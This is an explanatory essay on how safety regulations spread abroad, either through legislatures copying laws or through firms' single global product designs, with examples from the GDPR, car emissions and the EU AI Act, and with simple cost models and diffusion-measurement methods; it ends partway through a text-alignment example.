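# How Safety Rules Spread: Legislative Copying and Firms' Global Product Design, from Data Protection to Frontier AI

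## The two routes, and how to tell them apart

A safety rule is a legal requirement that protects people from a harmful product or practice, such as a limit on car exhaust or a duty to test a chemical before selling it. Governments write these rules for their own territory, but some change what companies do in places where the rules have no legal force. Scholars of law, economics and politics have debated for some thirty years how and how often this happens.

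The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in 2018, spread beyond the EU in two ways. One was through companies' global policies. In the spring of that year, Google, Facebook and several other technology companies announced changes to their handling of personal data to meet the new law, and they applied the revised policies to customers everywhere. Americans got the new policies too, although American law imposed much lighter duties and, as the legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter points out in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), the GDPR does not cover dealings between American businesses and American consumers.

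In Brazil the change came through the legislature. The GDPR inspired the country's 2020 data protection law, according to *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (Crum, 2025). Brazilian authorities enforce the law, and Brazilian companies must obey it even if they have no European customers.

Brazil engaged in legislative copying, in which a jurisdiction adopts a law or rule modelled on one that already exists elsewhere. Google and Facebook engaged in global product design, in which a firm applies one jurisdiction's rule to what it sells or does in places where that rule does not bind it. Much of the literature calls copying *de jure* diffusion and product design *de facto* diffusion. In both cases, the strict market is the jurisdiction with the more demanding rule, and the lax market is the one without it.

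*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) lays out a firm's global product design as a decision tree with two decisions. The firm can leave the strict market or delay its product there (withdrawal). If it stays, it can sell a compliant version in the strict market and another version elsewhere (differentiation). The firm spreads the rule only if it stays and sells the compliant version elsewhere too. The paper also treats diffusion as a matter of degree, which is sensible because a company can apply one requirement of a law abroad without the others. Legislatures also copy only parts of laws in some cases.

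### Laws that bind foreign firms directly

Many laws have extraterritorial reach, meaning they apply directly to foreign firms that serve the jurisdiction's market. This involves no copying of laws and no choice of product design. The GDPR imposes duties and possible penalties on companies outside the EU for actions that have effects inside it. The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024, contains two such provisions. Czerniawski (2024), as summarized by AI World, describes both laws as taking a "destination approach", under which a law applies according to where the effect or the output lands.

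Newspapers and politicians tend to call all of this "the Brussels effect". Graham Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, an article of 2024, objects to the loose usage and separates four effects:

- extraterritorial application of the EU law itself
- emulation by legislatures in other countries
- voluntary adoption by companies in their global operations
- adoption in international agreements and technical standards, which countries then write into their own law

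Emulation is legislative copying, and voluntary adoption by companies is global product design. International agreements and standards are an indirect form of copying, since a national legislature or standards body still has to act before anyone's duties change. Extraterritorial application belongs to neither route. When a developer in San Francisco changes its chatbot for users in Paris because EU law requires it, it is complying with the law of a place where it does business. The rule has spread only if the developer also gives users in Ohio the changed chatbot.

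Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published before the Act passed, makes the same distinction. It predicts that the Act will affect AI systems around the world, but uses the term "Brussels effect" only for cases where the EU's market of 450 million consumers turns an EU rule into a worldwide standard.

Some cases, such as global mergers, are on the boundary between the two routes. Two American companies that want to merge may need approval from the EU's competition authority, and if it refuses, they cannot merge in America alone. In the 2021 interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford, the law professor who coined "Brussels effect", gives global mergers as an example of conduct that a firm cannot divide between markets. Frankenreiter classifies them under laws that require firms active in the EU to arrange their worldwide operations accordingly. His classification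 fits the definitions above better, because EU law governs the whole merger, so the firms do not decide whether to extend it.

### From the California effect to the Brussels effect

Until the 1990s, people usually feared that trade between places with different rules would cause a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their standards to attract business. David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, argued in his 1995 book *Trading Up* that trade often pushes standards up. He named the pattern after California, and his main example was car exhaust. *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S* (Ma and Woods, 2022), a radio interview with Vogel, recounts that Los Angeles had severe air pollution in the 1970s and that, when Congress was passing the Clean Air Act, California sought an exemption that would let it set stricter limits than the federal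 ones.

In its original sense, the California effect led to legislative copying. Frankenreiter found that Vogel's book described companies that already met the higher standard and lobbied for similar rules in other jurisdictions, which tilted the politics there towards regulation. Vogel did not suggest that carmakers redesigned the cars they sold in states without a similar rule. In the usual retelling, though, carmakers spread California's rule by themselves because one clean model for the whole country was cheaper than two. Later writers applied the name to global product design, which has caused much confusion.

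It was also unclear how general California's influence was. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking*, studied states' pollution control costs between 1977 and 1994 and found that California played at best a minor role. They measured overall spending on pollution abatement, so their result casts doubt on generalising from the car case, but not on the car case itself.

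Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, extended the idea from American states to the world economy and gave it a new name. She published a shorter version, *Exporting Standards*, in 2014 and a book-length one in 2020. Her central claim is that market forces alone can turn an EU rule into a global one, given five conditions. These include a large market and non-divisibility, meaning that selling different versions in different places is impossible or costs more than it saves. Foreign companies would often prefer a laxer rule, but they adjust because losing European customers would cost them more than complying.

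Bradford's 2014 article also argues that exporters change their products first. Having paid for the change, they lobby their own governments to impose the same standard on domestic competitors who do not export. Governments sometimes respond by copying the law, but often the EU rule governs the exporters' business without any change in the law at home. In the 2021 interview, Bradford gave more reasons for copying. Governments also adopt EU-style rules because the EU has experience and bargaining power, and because its detailed texts, available in many languages, are easy for a country with a small civil service to emulate. None of these reasons requires products to change first, so the 2014 sequence is only one way copying can begin.

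Crum doubts the picture of one leader and many followers. He contrasts it with "experimentalist governance", a theory by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin in which no jurisdiction sets the rules for the rest. Regulators facing the same uncertain problem watch each other's results and borrow selectively, and the EU borrows from others too. Crum puts this theory and the Brussels effect at different points on one spectrum, and he thinks the AI Act's influence will be nearer the experimentalist end. If he is right, there will often be no clear answer to which country copied which.

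### Frontier models and the promises about them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several US state laws define it as a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers of frontier models publish safety frameworks, which state the severe risks they test for (such as help with making biological weapons), the thresholds at which they act and the safeguards they then apply. A safety commitment is a developer's promise, voluntary or legally required, about testing, safeguarding, reporting on or withholding a frontier model. Signatories to the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI can use a set of these commitments to show that they comply with the AI Act. A commitment can spread by either route. Greenleaf gives Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, as an example of a company voluntarily extending EU rules to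 its global operations.

### The problem of proof

Similar laws in two countries are weak evidence of copying. Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, define policy diffusion as a process in which government A's behaviour influences government B's. That influence is hard to observe. Elkins and Simmons, writing about waves of economic liberalisation, describe two ways in which governments can adopt the same policy at about the same time, and so form a cluster on a map, without influencing each other. They may all be reacting to a shared event such as a currency crisis, or they may be the sort of government that prefers the policy anyway.

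Data on American states show how hard it is to tell copying from independent adoption. DellaVigna and Kim (2025) studied 602 state policies from the past seven decades to find what predicts whether a state will adopt a policy that others already have. Between 1950 and 2000, the best predictors were adoption by nearby states and similarity in voters' policy preferences. Since 2000, the best predictor has been party alignment. These patterns are all consistent with states copying those they see as similar to themselves. But states with similar voters would also pass similar laws independently, and neighbours could do so because they often share industries and weather. The predictors therefore narrow the possible explanations but don't establish that states copied each other.

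Direct evidence of copying, such as borrowed wording or a record of legislators citing the foreign law, is better. But borrowed wording shows only where the text came from, not why the legislature acted. A government that had already decided to regulate may copy a foreign law to avoid drafting its own, and Bradford's remarks about small civil services suggest that some do. In that case, copying shaped the law's content, but the government would have passed some kind of law anyway.

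An alternative explanation is that a company sells the safer product everywhere because customers everywhere will pay for it, or because a single high standard helps its reputation. Frankenreiter distinguishes this from uniformity that a firm chooses to save the cost of differentiation, and he tested which explained how websites responded to the GDPR. If cost were the reason, websites with a larger share of European visitors should have been more likely to give everyone the same protection, and so should smaller websites, for which running a second system is relatively more expensive. He looked at 70 American websites that had strengthened their privacy policies in 2018. The share of European visitors made no significant difference, and larger sites were more likely to treat everyone alike. That counts against cost as the main reason, at least for rights written into privacy policies, which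 are easy to restrict by country. Frankenreiter acknowledges that changes to a site's underlying structure may be harder to restrict.

A foreign law can still affect a firm's product even when the firm is responding to customer demand. Frankenreiter gives several reasons why a firm might offer a safer product only after such a law is passed. Buyers may take the law as assurance of quality they could not judge for themselves, or it may draw their attention to a danger they had overlooked. The law may also force the firm to pay a one-off development cost, after which selling the improved product elsewhere becomes profitable. In all these cases, the product sold outside the law's jurisdiction would not have changed without the law, but the firm remains free to reverse the change there.

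### What each route predicts

Copying, product design and extraterritorial reach leave different traces.

| | Legislative copying | Global product design | Extraterritorial reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which comes first abroad, the law or the product change? | The law. Firms adjust to it. | The product change. A law may follow or never come. | Neither. Foreign firms change what they do for the strict market only. |
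| Do products differ where no law requires them to match? | Yes, wherever the legislature has not copied the rule. | No. | Yes. |
| What happens when the original rule is relaxed? | The copy stays in force until its own legislature changes it. | The firm can drop the feature everywhere. | The duty lapses for foreign firms too. |
| Who can enforce the rule abroad? | Local regulators and courts. | Nobody. Local authorities can at most hold the firm to its public promises. | The original regulator, for dealings with its own market. |

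Timing is the easiest of these to check and the easiest to misread. A firm that expects a law at home may change its product early, which will look like global product design. It may also change early to prevent the law. Frankenreiter suggests that Google and Facebook may have extended European privacy rights to Americans partly to persuade regulators that the United States needed no new law. Kevin Davis, a law professor who studied the same spillover, says in NYU Law's 2024 interview *Catching Spills* that voluntary protections could either make federal legislation easier to pass or remove the reason for it.

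Comparing a firm's products across countries requires looking at its practices as well as its documents. According to Frankenreiter, Facebook had one privacy policy worldwide but automatically turned on facial recognition for users outside the EU.

The most informative test would be to relax a rule, but that rarely happens, so a firm's own decision to withdraw a protection can serve instead. In April 2018, the American privacy policy of Airbnb, the home-rental platform, let users ask the company to erase their personal information, wherever they lived. By January 2019, users could request full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions". The GDPR had not changed, and American users had no right under it to invoke. If a state legislature had copied the right to erasure, Airbnb could not have withdrawn it there without that legislature's consent.

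The two routes can also operate in sequence. In Bradford's account, exporters first adjust to a foreign rule and then lobby for similar rules at home. A law copied after exporters have redesigned their products changes little about what they sell. It mainly affects local firms that never exported, and it limits the exporters' freedom to return to their old designs.

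## When a firm ships one product everywhere

When a large market tightens a safety rule, a firm that also sells in places with looser rules can sell the compliant product everywhere, sell two versions, or leave the strict market. Bradford's theory gives the conditions under which the firm will sell the compliant product everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung restate those conditions as a comparison of costs, which makes it easier to see when the theory should fail.

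### The five conditions

Bradford argues that a jurisdiction's rules become global only if it has a large market and the capacity to regulate, prefers strict rules, and regulates targets that cannot move elsewhere. Firms must also be unable to vary their products or conduct profitably from one market to another. Kullas, Küsters and Spiegelhalter (2026), in *Brussels Defect Instead of Brussels Effect*, point out that each condition can hold to different degrees, so a rule may spread in one industry but not in another.

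Complying with a large market's rules is worth the expense when a firm sells a lot there compared with what it sells, or could sell, elsewhere. Bradford cites an EU directive on scrapped vehicles, which regulates recyclable parts and toxic heavy metals in cars. It had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, while Korean and Japanese carmakers with a strong European business adjusted to it. The industry also has to be international. Siegmann and Anderljung observe that EU chemicals rules spread through a global industry, while EU metals rules did not spread because most metal firms sell within one region.

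Online services depend on a large market more than makers of goods do. A manufacturer that gives up on Europe can try to sell its goods elsewhere, but an online service is usually already available in the rest of the world, so it simply loses the European revenue, as the Centre for European Reform's *In tech, the death of the Brussels effect is greatly exaggerated* (2023) argues. The paper put Europe's share of revenue at 22% for Meta, Facebook's owner, and 24% for Apple.

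Regulatory capacity means the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish firms that break them. If a regulator lacks that power, firms can ignore its rules even in its own market, and then they have no compliant product to sell elsewhere. Enforcement can differ greatly between places with similar laws. On toy safety, Siegmann and Anderljung cite research finding that the EU had ten times as many recalls of Chinese children's toys as the United States. Regulators who lack expertise may draft rules badly, which makes them cost more to obey and gives firms more reason to leave. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which Siegmann and Anderljung considered nearly impossible.

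To shape a product sold worldwide, a jurisdiction's rules must also be the strictest the firm faces on at least one point, because the firm designs that product to satisfy its most demanding market. Bradford notes that the United States had stricter rules on corporate governance than the EU after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, so the EU could not set the world standard there. If two jurisdictions are each stricter on a different feature, a firm that cannot sell a different version in each may end up with a product that meets stricter requirements overall than either government set.

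A firm can ship one product everywhere only when the rules are compatible. Siegmann and Anderljung assume, as a simplification, that a product that meets EU rules is legal everywhere else. Where rules conflict, the firm has to make two versions. The Centre for European Reform accuses the EU of causing this kind of split itself, because European data protection authorities have made it harder to move Europeans' data abroad, and global firms increasingly have to treat that data separately.

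The fourth condition is that whatever the rule targets can't easily move elsewhere to avoid it. Consumers rarely emigrate to avoid a product rule, but money moves easily. If the EU taxed financial transactions, Bradford suggests, traders could move their business to financial centres outside it. Siegmann and Anderljung widen this condition to include how much sales fall when compliance makes a product more expensive or worse. They expect sales to be more sensitive in the market with laxer rules, because customers there can switch to a rival's non-compliant product.

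A firm may also move a regulated activity abroad and keep its customers. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, call this evasion. Their example is Google Books, for which Google scanned books in the United States, where copyright law has a fair-use defence, while European readers could still use the service. Evasion is easier for digital services than for physical goods, which customs officers can seize. *AI regulation* still describes it as fairly rare, partly because governments can respond by extending their laws to conduct abroad.

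These four conditions are enough to make a firm comply in the strict market. Whether customers elsewhere also receive the compliant product depends on non-divisibility, which Bradford said in the 2021 interview is the most analytically important part of her theory. Without it, the rule does not spread beyond the strict market. Film distributors sell DVDs with different regional codes, and a foreign employer can follow EU rules on working hours in Europe without extending them to its staff elsewhere. Carmakers also build cars to meet different exhaust limits.

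### What one version costs, and what two cost

Siegmann and Anderljung treat non-divisibility as the difference between the money a firm gives up by selling the compliant product in the lax market and the money it pays to keep a second, non-compliant product for that market.

A high fixed cost of compliance can drive a firm out of a strict market, but it gives a firm that stays no reason to sell different versions in different markets. The firm pays this cost whether or not it sells the compliant product elsewhere. The cost includes redesigning the product, writing the documentation and setting up a system to manage risk. The European Commission estimated that its AI Act proposal would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a "high-risk" system, the Act's term for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17%.

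Keeping two versions of a product costs most when they have to diverge early in production, which Siegmann and Anderljung call early forking. To build an AI system, a developer chooses a design, collects data, trains a model, often adjusts it for a particular use, and then builds an interface for customers. A rule that chatbots must identify themselves as machines affects only the interface, so the developer can add a line of text for European users at almost no cost. A rule about the training data may require a second training run, which leaves the developer with two models to maintain. In an example of late forking from the car industry, Tesla used a software update to limit its Autopilot driver-assistance system in Europe after a change in the rules, and left its cars elsewhere as they were.

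Studies to prove that a medical device is safe and effective account for much of its development cost. A second version could be expensive because the manufacturer might have to repeat them. Manufacturers therefore tend to design one device that meets both European and American requirements.

Some costs of differentiation have little to do with engineering. The firm has to identify which customers are in the strict market, and it will spend more on this if the penalty for a mistake is high. Siegmann and Anderljung expect this cost to be low, because checking an internet address or offering the product through a European app store will probably be enough. The firm also has to satisfy the lax market's rules for the second version, and it can reuse less of the paperwork it prepared for the first.

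Selling one version has its own costs. Some compliance expenses, such as the wages of people who oversee a system or review what users post, grow with the number of customers. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 report that Facebook used between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators. A firm that applies a rule requiring such staff worldwide has to hire enough of them to cover all its customers. The compliant product may also sell less well because it costs more or lacks a feature that customers like. This loss is smaller when a few large firms dominate the market and all adopt the strict rule, since customers then cannot switch to a laxer rival. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest this may explain why Google, Facebook and other large companies applied the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech worldwide.

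Compliance can also raise sales where buyers take it as a sign of quality. The CE mark, which manufacturers put on products that meet EU safety rules, has this effect in Australia and New Zealand. In other countries, buyers may see only a higher price.

A firm that already runs separate European and non-European versions of a product is likely to keep them apart, because it has already paid for the duplication and applying a new rule to both would mean upgrading two systems instead of one. Siegmann and Anderljung expect firms in industries that replace their products often to move toward a single design, since each replacement gives them another chance to adopt one.

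### A decision rule

These costs reduce to a short rule. Let P be the firm's profit in the strict market before fixed costs, F the fixed cost of compliance and D the cost of keeping two versions. Let x be the profit the firm loses in the lax market by selling the compliant version there, counting both lost sales and the extra running costs. If the ordinary product earns L in the lax market, the firm's total profit is:

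- one version: P + L − F − x
- two versions: P + L − F − D
- withdrawal: L

A firm that stays in the strict market ships one version everywhere if the cost of doing so, x, is below the cost of maintaining separate versions, D. It stays only if its profit from the strict market before these costs, P, exceeds the cost of compliance, F, plus the smaller of x and D.

The figures below are invented. In both rows, the lax market yields 70, compliance costs 5 and a second version costs 4. The rows differ only in the profit available in the strict market.

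| Strict-market profit | One version | Two versions | Withdrawal | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = 30 | 95 − x | 91 | 70 | One version if x is below 4, otherwise two |
| P = 8 | 73 − x | 69 | 70 | One version if x is below 3, otherwise withdrawal |

With P at 30, the firm stays in the strict market whatever x is, and x affects only whether the lax market gets the compliant product. With P at 8, keeping two versions is never the best choice, because it earns 69 and withdrawal earns 70. The firm complies everywhere if x is below 3. Otherwise it withdraws from the strict market and keeps selling the ordinary product in the lax one.

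Costly differentiation therefore does not always help a rule to spread. If D in the second row fell from 4 to 1, two versions would earn 72. If x is 2, the firm would then sell two versions instead of one, and the lax market would lose the safer product. If x is 5, it would sell two versions instead of withdrawing, and the strict market would gain a product. Bradford concentrates on the first effect because she thinks firms can rarely afford to abandon Europe. For a firm with modest European sales or a very expensive rule, the second effect matters as much. Raising F from 5 to 27 would put the firm in the first row in the same position as the firm in the second.

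A larger lax market makes diffusion less likely, because much of D is a fixed engineering cost, while x tends to grow with sales. If the compliant version costs the firm 5% of its lax-market profit, x is 3.5 when that profit is 70, and one version is cheaper than two. If the profit rises to 100, x becomes 5 and the firm does better with two. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated in 2022 that the EU had at least 15% of the world AI market. That is large enough to make most developers want to stay, but most of their sales could still be outside the EU, where small losses per customer add up.

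If buyers in the lax market prefer the compliant version, x is negative. The firm then sells that version everywhere even if a second version would cost nothing, so non-divisibility does not affect its choice.

Withdrawal can also be temporary. A firm that delays a launch gives up only part of P, and Siegmann and Anderljung expect some developers to sell elsewhere first and pay for EU compliance later. According to the Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025), technology firms increasingly withhold services from Europeans and blame EU law, and AI developers have held back some releases too. Such statements are weak evidence that the law is the cause, because a firm that wants a looser rule has reason to exaggerate the cost of the existing one. In 2023, the Centre for European Reform noted that firms threatening to leave or withhold services usually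 backtracked fairly quickly.

### Legal, technical and economic non-divisibility

Bradford gives three reasons why a firm may be unable to divide its product or conduct. They differ in how high they set D and how long they are likely to last.

A transaction is legally non-divisible when the law leaves no way to split it. In 2001 the European Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, and the deal could not go ahead anywhere, even though both companies were American and the American authorities had cleared it. D is effectively infinite in such a case, but this case, like other global mergers, is an example of extraterritorial reach.

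Technical non-divisibility applies when a firm cannot separate its markets with its existing technology. Bradford's main example is Google, which found it difficult to isolate its European data and so adjusted its global operations to European privacy standards. She concedes that new technology may make such separation possible, and that firms have an incentive to develop it. Technical non-divisibility can therefore weaken even if the rule does not change.

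She also puts the EU's emissions trading scheme for airlines under this heading. As she describes it, the scheme required permits for the entire flight to or from a European airport, although only 9% of the emissions on a flight from San Francisco to London occurred in EU airspace. An airline could in principle stop on an Atlantic island to shorten the leg that needed permits, but the longer journey would have put off passengers. She uses the stopover to show how technical and economic obstacles overlap. But because the scheme covered the whole flight, this too is mainly a case of extraterritorial reach.

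Economic non-divisibility applies where a firm could make two versions but would lose money by doing so (D is above x in the decision rule). When the EU required a common charger, Apple replaced the iPhone's own connector worldwide. Farmers could grow genetically modified crops for America and conventional ones for Europe, but they would have to keep pollen from drifting between fields, use separate equipment, storage and shipping containers, and trace each crop from the farm to the consumer. Some American farmers instead decided to grow only varieties the EU had approved, wherever they sold them.

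Economic non-divisibility is the clearest form of global product design, because the firm has a real choice.

### The objection that firms can usually differentiate

The case for economic non-divisibility is weaker for software, because a firm can often make it run differently in Europe without building a second production line. The Centre for European Reform lists several companies that did so. After EU antitrust action, Microsoft produced versions of Windows without its own media player or browser, and Google changed how it listed comparison-shopping sites, but both limited the changes to the EU. Meta likewise offered a paid version of Facebook and Instagram, designed to comply with the GDPR, only in the EU. Firms also vary privacy settings by region.

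The think tank accepts that splitting a product can be hard. Social networks combine different people's data whenever one user comments on another's post, so treating Europeans' data separately is technically complex. Developers of large AI models benefit from more data and more human feedback, which makes a model for Europe alone unattractive. But D is low for many other software rules, so a firm will sell one version only if x is even lower.

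Bradford replied in the 2021 interview that some firms could divide their production but choose not to. They may want one global brand, or to show customers and investors that they hold themselves to high standards. Some also cannot risk customers elsewhere concluding that the company takes less care of them than of Europeans. Siegmann and Anderljung also cite pressure from employees, since staff at large technology companies have campaigned against their employers' conduct before.

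The reply is plausible, and it fits Frankenreiter's finding that the share of European visitors did not predict which American websites gave everyone the same privacy rights. But it changes the theory, because the firm now extends the rule mainly out of concern for what customers and staff would think, and the cost of running two versions matters much less. This concern gives firms little reason to extend a safeguard that nobody notices, and it may discourage them from extending one that irritates people. The Centre for European Reform makes the second point about its own examples, saying that the reputational risk reverses when EU rules hold back an innovation or force changes that few consumers want.

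The theory could also become circular. If a concern for reputation counts as non-divisibility, every firm that sells one version meets the condition, so the condition cannot predict anything. To test the theory, a researcher would have to estimate D and x, including the effect on reputation, before seeing what the firm does.

Kullas and colleagues surveyed 40 companies together with wvib, a German industry association. Of these companies, 45% agreed completely and 27.5% agreed in part that their products must meet EU requirements when sold outside the EU. Seventy percent considered this a disadvantage overall, and half rated higher production costs a very significant disadvantage. Firms that sold the compliant version abroad because customers preferred it would be unlikely to answer this way.

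However, the survey cannot show that these firms were avoiding the cost of a second version. The question covered requirements that apply "de jure or de facto", so a company whose foreign customers live under a law copied from the EU would have given the same answer as one that chose a single design. Asked what drives the worldwide use of EU product requirements, 70% of the firms pointed to the EU's influence on international standards and 50% to the strictness of its rules. Many of them may therefore have been meeting standards that other countries had already adopted.

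## How legislatures copy each other's rules

In 1980, about twenty countries had a competition law, which restricts monopolies and price-fixing. By 2006 more than a hundred did, according to *The International Diffusion of Competition Laws*. Most governments don't say whether they borrowed from others, but Siegmann and Anderljung quote Ma Xiuhong, a former Chinese vice minister of commerce, as saying that China "has borrowed many experiences of European Competition Law". The quotation doesn't explain why China borrowed. The reason matters for safety rules because a government that copies a rule after seeing it work will probably try to enforce it, while one that copies to please a trading partner may not.

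### Why governments copy

In their introduction to a journal issue on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) distinguish four causes of copying: learning, competition, coercion and emulation. They also suggest how a researcher could detect each one.

A government learns when the results of a policy elsewhere change its beliefs about what works. If governments learn this way, they should adopt policies after seeing evidence of success. But they can learn badly, by noticing only a few conspicuous successes or only the evidence that suits them. Lee and Strang studied cuts in public employment in rich countries and found that governments responded to signs that cuts had helped other economies, but largely ignored signs that larger public sectors had helped growth.

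When competition drives copying, a government adopts a rule because it fears losing investment or export sales to a country that adopted it first. It is therefore likely to follow its closest commercial rivals, which may not include the largest economy. Developing countries, for example, were much more likely to sign investment treaties once their main competitors had done so. Competition can also discourage governments from copying safety rules, since a government may delay a costly rule until its neighbours have it.

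Coercion means that a powerful country or organisation changes what a weaker government stands to gain or lose. To prove coercion, a researcher has to identify who applied the pressure, show that they wanted the policy and trace how the pressure reached the government. Even then the case may be unclear. Simmons and colleagues cite research finding that governments often accept loans from the International Monetary Fund because they want someone else to impose the conditions. Gilardi (2016) sees a consensus on three mechanisms, learning, emulation and competition, and does not include coercion.

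Emulation means copying a policy because respected or similar countries have it, whatever its results. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) use two children to distinguish emulation from learning. The child who learns sees somebody touch a hot burner and avoids it, while the child who emulates jumps off a garage roof because an older brother did. If countries are emulating each other, adoption should depend little on the policy's success and more on shared language, religion or membership of the same professional networks.

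Siegmann and Anderljung instead sort copying by how an EU rule reaches a foreign legislature. Their "blueprint" channel covers voluntary adoption, whether the government is learning or emulating. They think this is most likely when the problem is already on the other country's agenda, the EU has legislated first and the EU promotes its version. A multilateral channel runs through international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where the EU has had considerable influence. Another channel, conditionality, is a form of coercion, most clearly when the EU offers easier market access to countries with equivalent rules. The EU's adequacy decisions work this way, allowing personal data to flow freely to countries with sufficient privacy protection.

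Their remaining channel begins with firms that already comply.

### From a compliant product to a copied law

Siegmann and Anderljung call this the de facto channel. It follows the order Bradford described in 2014, with exporters changing their products first and lobbying at home afterwards:

1. An exporter that has redesigned its product for a strict market sells the compliant version at home too. Rivals that sell only at home keep making the ordinary product, which may be cheaper, and take some of its customers.
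2. The exporter asks its own government to impose the foreign rule on those rivals.
3. The rivals lobby against the rule. Siegmann and Anderljung expect the exporters to lobby more effectively if they are few and large, because they can then cooperate more easily.
4. Legislators find the rule easier to pass than before, because part of the industry already meets it and will bear little extra cost.

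The decision rule for product design also shows when an exporter would profit from lobbying for a home law. Without one, the exporter loses the smaller of x, the profit it gives up by selling the compliant version at home, and D, the cost of keeping two versions. A home law would force its rivals to comply too, so customers could no longer switch to a laxer product, but the exporter might still lose some profit at home, y. Apart from the costs of lobbying and paperwork, the exporter gains from the law if y is smaller than both x and D. In the invented cases below, D is 4.

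| Exporter's situation at home | x | y | Effect of a home law on its profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the compliant version and loses customers to cheaper rivals | 3 | 1 | Gains 2 |
| Sells the ordinary version, because compliance is expensive for every unit sold | 6 | 5 | Loses 1 |
| Sells the compliant version at a premium to buyers who value safety | −2 | 0 | Loses 2 |

The exporter in the last row would rather have no law, because its safer product would no longer stand out. A firm that complies worldwide may therefore oppose legislators who want to copy the rule, depending partly on why it complies.

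The evidence for this channel is thin. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear case that started with an EU rule. European companies under the EU's scheme for environmental management and auditing joined with the green movement to spread the scheme's standard, and in 1996 ISO adopted a version of it as ISO 14001. The case supports only part of the sequence, because the EU scheme was voluntary and ISO writes standards, not laws. After the GDPR took effect, executives of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Apple and Microsoft gave speeches calling for similar American legislation, but Siegmann and Anderljung could not tell how much lobbying lay behind them.

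They found more examples within the United States, where car exhaust limits and other environmental standards moved from state law to federal law, so they think an EU-style rule is most likely to reach Washington through the states. American companies would probably fight the state law at first and then ask Congress to apply it to everyone.

### Following adoptions over time

To distinguish copying from coincidence, researchers track many governments over many years. They often use an event-history model, which estimates the chance that a government without a policy will adopt it in a given year. Once a government adopts the policy, it drops out of the data. A simple model for countries is:

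ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (own traits) + c × (share of linked countries that have adopted)

Here p is the country's chance of adopting that year, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. The term a varies by year to account for events that affect every country equally. Own traits might include national income, the party in power and the size of the affected industry. Linked countries could be neighbours, trade rivals or members of the same organisation. If c is clearly above zero after the model has allowed for a country's own traits, the country is more likely to adopt when its linked countries have, which suggests copying. A researcher can test one cause of copying against another by changing the definition of "linked".

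Shipan and Volden used a model of this kind to study the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They recorded when each city restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes. They gave each cause its own measure:

- for learning, the share of the state's population already living under a local rule of the same kind
- for competition, the number of people in cities within ten miles that lacked the rule, relative to the city's own population
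- for imitation (their word for emulation), whether the nearest bigger city had the rule
- for coercion, whether the state had passed its own law, and whether that law barred cities from acting

When Shipan and Volden tested learning alone, a ten-point rise in the share of people covered raised a city's odds of adopting by 49%. A city with a 2% chance of adopting in a given year would then have a chance of about 3%. When they tested imitation alone, a city was three times as likely to adopt if its nearest bigger neighbour had done so. When the model included all four causes, the learning effect fell to about 38% and the imitation effect to about 1.6 times the odds, because a bigger neighbour's rule also counts towards the state total. Studies that measure only one cause are therefore likely to exaggerate its effect.

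When Shipan and Volden used adoptions from two years earlier, the estimated effect of imitation fell by almost half, while the estimates for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. This is what one would expect if cities imitate quickly or not at all. Shipan and Volden had no direct measure of whether each city's rule worked, so they treated wide adoption without repeal as a sign of success. Their findings are therefore clearer evidence that cities followed each other than that cities studied how well the rules worked.

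Coercion in this study mostly stopped rules from spreading. A state law barring local action cut a city's odds of adopting a rule by 94%, and the tobacco industry lobbied for such laws for that reason. North Carolina gave its localities three months to act before its law took effect, and they passed 89 new regulations, compared with 16 in all the years before.

### Common causes

In *Introduction*, an earlier draft of their article, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2004) compare a shared shock to a sudden downpour, in which everyone puts up an umbrella without copying anybody. The yearly term in an event-history model accounts for a shock that hits all countries equally, but if a shock hits some harder than others, the model can account for it only if the researcher can measure it. If contaminated food sickened people in three neighbouring countries and each then passed a food safety law, the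 results could easily look like evidence of copying.

The order in which countries pass laws can help show who copied whom, but it can also mislead. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a draft law can influence other governments, so the country that adopts first may have borrowed from one that adopts later. They recommend tracing particular routes of influence, such as officials' statements or negotiations. This takes much longer than fitting a statistical model, but it can show that a government knew of the foreign rule and used it.

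### Matching the wording

Another approach is to compare the texts of laws. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) did this for about 500,000 bills introduced in American state legislatures between 2008 and 2015. It used the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists developed to match genetic sequences. The algorithm finds the stretches of two texts that match best, with the words in the same order, while allowing for small changes. A pair of matching words adds 3 points, a pair of different words subtracts 2, and a word with no counterpart in the other text (a gap) subtracts 3.

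Take two invented clauses:

- State A: "A manufacturer shall report a serious defect to the agency within ten days."
- State B: "Any importer shall report a serious safety defect to the department within ten days."

The algorithm draws up a grid with the words of one clause down the side and the words of the other along the top. Each cell M(i, j) holds the best score for any alignment that ends with word i of the first clause and word j of the second:

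M(i, j) = the largest of M(i−1, j−1) + s, M(i−1, j) − 3, M(i, j−1) − 3, and 0

where s is 3 if the two words match and −2 if they don't. The zero allows an alignment to start afresh anywhere, so the different openings of the two clauses don't count against the matching part. The program then finds the highest score in the grid and works backwards to recover the alignment:

| State A | shall | report | a | serious | (gap) | defect | to | the | agency | within | ten | days |
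|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
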